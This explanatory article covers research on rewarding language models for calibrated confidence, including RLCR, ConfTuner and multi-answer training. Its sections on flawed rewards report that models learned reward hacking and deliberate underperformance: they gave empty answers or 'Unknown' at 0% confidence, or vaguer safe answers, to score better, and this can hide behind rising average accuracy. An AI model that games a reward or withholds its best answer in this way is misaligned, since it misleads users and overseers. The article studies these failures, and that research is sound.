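### Why rewarding right answers alone favours guessing

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer gets 0.3 on average, while answering "I don't know" gets 0, so the reward favours guessing. The reward is also the same whether the model presents its guess as a guess or as a certainty, so it doesn't discourage overstated confidence, though it doesn't directly favour it either.

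Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several passages of text. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, it nearly always gave a figure between 90% and 100%, although it answered only 63% of the questions correctly. On tasks it had not trained on, only about 30% of the answers it rated at 80% to 90% were right.

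### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues' alternative is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

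p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Whatever answer the model gives, its expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That score is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for accuracy is essential because, under the Brier loss alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration error and accuracy were both zero.

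The reward for accuracy must also be large enough relative to the penalty on confidence. The table gives the expected reward of a model that reports its confidence honestly, under RLCR and under two variants, one that doubles the Brier loss and one that replaces it with the logarithmic loss.

| Chance the answer is right | RLCR | Doubled Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
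| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the doubled Brier loss, a model whose best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right would get more reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With the logarithmic loss, the threshold is about 65%.

To avoid the problem, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. The logarithmic loss violates this condition at low confidence. At 1%, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.01, or −3.6, while a wrong one earns −0.01. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 to 5 would fix the problem at 1% but not at 0.1%, and because the loss has no upper limit, no finite bonus would fix it at every confidence level. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*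 (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the condition also works when the bonus depends on the stated confidence. If the score is proper and a wrong answer never earns more when given with higher confidence, a developer only needs to check the condition as confidence approaches zero.

### Results on trained and untrained tasks

Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each depend on two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with information missing. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with the original model and with the standard reward for right answers. The last two columns are averages over tasks that the models did not train on, six for the HotpotQA models and five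 for the mathematics models.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
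| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the trained tasks, the RLCR model was almost as accurate as the model trained with the standard reward and much better calibrated. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, where the standard reward made calibration worse. But RLCR's calibration error on those tasks was still 0.21, meaning that stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

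On HotpotQA, the Brier score was 0.37 with the standard reward and 0.21 with RLCR. A model that was right 62% of the time and always reported 62% confidence would have scored 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from reporting lower confidence.

RLCR made the confidence reports more informative as well as better calibrated. With the standard reward, a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one no more often than chance. With RLCR, it did so 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other tasks.

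The averages also hide differences between tasks. On a test of common-sense reasoning, each model answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The model trained with the standard reward looked well calibrated there only because its usual very high confidence happened to match its accuracy.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To test how much this helped, Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the standard reward to write the same analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward.

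### Scoring only the confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model's confidence without rewarding its answers. The model first answers a question, and the researchers record whether it was right. They then read off the probability the model assigns to each confidence it could state, from 0% to 100%. The training loss is the average Brier loss over these possible statements:

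Σᵢ qᵢ(c − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the probability that the model states i%.

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to state 60% or 90%. The loss is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.585, and training shifts probability towards the lower figure. A right answer would shift it towards the higher one. Over many questions, the model minimises its expected loss by always stating the available figure closest to its chance of being right. Because the loss treats the answer as fixed, training does not reward the model for answering badly.

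The researchers used 2,000 HotpotQA questions, and training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows the calibration errors, with the last two columns averaged over four other tasks: school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning questions, and questions about common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
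|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by three percentage points for Llama and by about one point or less for the others. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its calibration error was 0.08 in mathematics but 0.23 on HotpotQA. Models trained to express their confidence as percentages also became better at giving their right answers a higher rating when they had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low".

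On questions that need several steps of reasoning, training cut Ministral's calibration error from 0.28 to 0.18, but its confidence was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both before and after training, its confidence separated them barely better than chance.

### Reporting several answers

When a model gives a single answer at 40% confidence, an assessor cannot see or score the alternatives that share the other 60%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss of the three confidences. For a feverish, underweight patient who was coughing up blood, for example, the model reported 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis.

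The table gives the calibration error of the model's first-ranked answer on three tasks. In the medical task, several diagnoses could count as correct. The HotpotQA questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Task | One answer, standard reward | One answer, RLCR | Three answers, standard reward | Three answers, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
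| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

In the medical task, the three-answer RLCR model found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by the one-answer model. But its first-ranked diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the one-answer model.

On HotpotQA, the three-answer model was much worse calibrated than the one-answer model. The right answer was among its three less than 30% of the time, so its confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%, but they strongly tended to add up to 100%. Puri and colleagues say the model could in principle have learned to avoid this by trying lower totals during training, but in practice it did not. Honest confidences get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but training may still fail to produce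 them.

Tan and colleagues found a related problem with rewards that make honesty optimal but penalise small errors more in one direction than in the other. Models trained with rewards that penalised overconfidence lightly tended to end up more overconfident than models trained with rewards that penalised it more heavily. The choice of proper score therefore matters, because training leaves some error and the score influences its direction.

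### When a wrong answer pays

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models would learn to exploit rewards that can favor wrong answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked information needed to answer them. The table shows its accuracy at three levels of difficulty under RLCR and the two flawed variants described earlier.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
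|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

RLCR had almost no effect on accuracy. With the doubled Brier loss, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The larger drop on hard questions fits the theory, because the model is less likely to get them right and so more likely to gain by giving up. The logarithmic loss reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level, as expected from its higher threshold of 65%. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which the researchers counted as wrong.

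The effect depended on the questions. On difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy almost to zero, while a model trained only for right answers scored between 39% and 53%, depending on the level. On easier mathematics problems, the doubled Brier loss barely reduced accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic loss gave up on nearly every question in an artificial guessing game, but still answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly.

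A developer who watches only average accuracy could miss this behaviour because, as Tan and colleagues point out, the average can rise during training while the model deliberately fails some questions. They found no sign of the problem when they reduced the weight of the logarithmic loss to about a fifth. In theory, this removes the incentive to fail deliberately when the model's answer has more than about a 0.5% chance of being right.

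### What the results say about honesty

A model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence reports its confidence accurately and openly declines to answer. But the flaw in the reward leads it to withhold its best answer, and a calibration check cannot detect this withholding.

This can happen because the model partly controls the event being scored. It can choose an answer whose correctness is easier to predict, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. RLCR removes the incentive to give an answer the model is sure is wrong, but it still rewards safe answers. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance that it was 1932. Answering "1932" has an expected reward of 0.36. If the marker would also accept "in the twentieth century", and the model is 99% sure of that, the vaguer answer has an expected reward of 0.98. Tests with a fixed list of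 short answers mostly prevent this, but ordinary conversation does not.

The results also do not establish that the models learned to report their beliefs, because the researchers compared stated confidence only with accuracy. Training could have corrected either a sincere overestimate or a misreport of the model's belief.

A system can learn to give well-calibrated confidence in another system's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama to estimate how likely GPT-4o's answers were to be right. On HotpotQA, Llama's calibration error was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's own confidence. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have used the text of the questions and answers. Damani and colleagues got a similar result with a separate classifier that read the questions and the model's answers. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, not far from RLCR's 0.03, though the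 gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger on unfamiliar tasks. A model that learns to assess its own answers could be using the same kind of evidence from the text.

Yamin and colleagues' test looks for information in a model's decisions that its stated probabilities leave out. Researchers could repeat it on a model before and after RLCR training. If the probabilities left out less information after training, that would be better evidence that RLCR brings them closer to the estimates that guide the model's behaviour.

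The training tasks also made honesty easier. The models gained nothing from how readers acted on their stated confidence, so the experiments did not test whether a proper score can outweigh such a gain. The researchers could also check the answers, though imperfectly. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the listed answer, so the model got the highest expected reward by reporting its chance of matching that wording, which could be lower than its chance of being right.

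All the trained models had roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model exploits a flawed reward depends partly on its size, so good behaviour in these models is limited evidence about much larger ones.

### An experiment on lying and omission

The main experiments in these four papers measure accuracy, calibration and related abilities. They do not test whether the training makes models lie less, omit fewer important facts or choose questions more fairly. Tan and colleagues come closest, showing that a flawed reward can change which questions a model tries to answer.

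Training a model to state its confidence accurately might also make it more honest in other ways. Anthropic's honesty training carried over to situations that its examples did not cover, but those examples involved prompts that encouraged deception. The questions used for RLCR give a model no reason to deceive, so RLCR might improve only the model's confidence estimates.

Researchers could test whether any change in honesty from RLCR comes from learning when to be confident or merely from practice at stating lower numbers. They would train three copies of the same model on the same questions. The first would get the standard reward for right answers, and the second would get RLCR. The third would get the same reward for right answers, but its confidence would be scored against whether a different, randomly chosen answer was right, so it would learn to report its average accuracy every time.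 Comparing the second and third copies would separate the two explanations.

The researchers would then give all three copies tasks unlike those in training:

- To test for lying, they would establish what each copy believes with neutral questions, as MASK does, and then give it a reason to state something else. They would count evasions separately from honest answers.
- To test for omission, they would give each copy a file containing a fact that should change a customer's decision, and see whether it mentions the fact without being asked. A direct question afterwards would confirm that it had noticed the fact.
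- To test for selective reporting, they would let each copy choose which of 100 questions to answer, once with a reward for its average score and once with no reward.

In the first two tests, the researchers would also ask for probabilities with and without an outside stake. If the RLCR copy gave a product a 60% chance of lasting five years when asked neutrally, but 85% when its instructions rewarded a sale, it would have learned calibration without learning to resist an incentive to misreport. If its figure stayed at 60% while the other two copies' figures rose, that would be evidence of a more general effect.

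The test for lying should record the confidence attached to each false statement. A model trained with RLCR might state a falsehood under pressure but add that it is only 5% confident. This would still be a lie by the definition in Anthropic's study. It might mislead a reader who saw only the statement, but probably not if the reader also saw the number.

The researchers would need about 1,500 independent questions for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a fall in the lie rate from 40% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to repeat the training several times with each reward, because two runs with the same reward can produce models that differ by chance.
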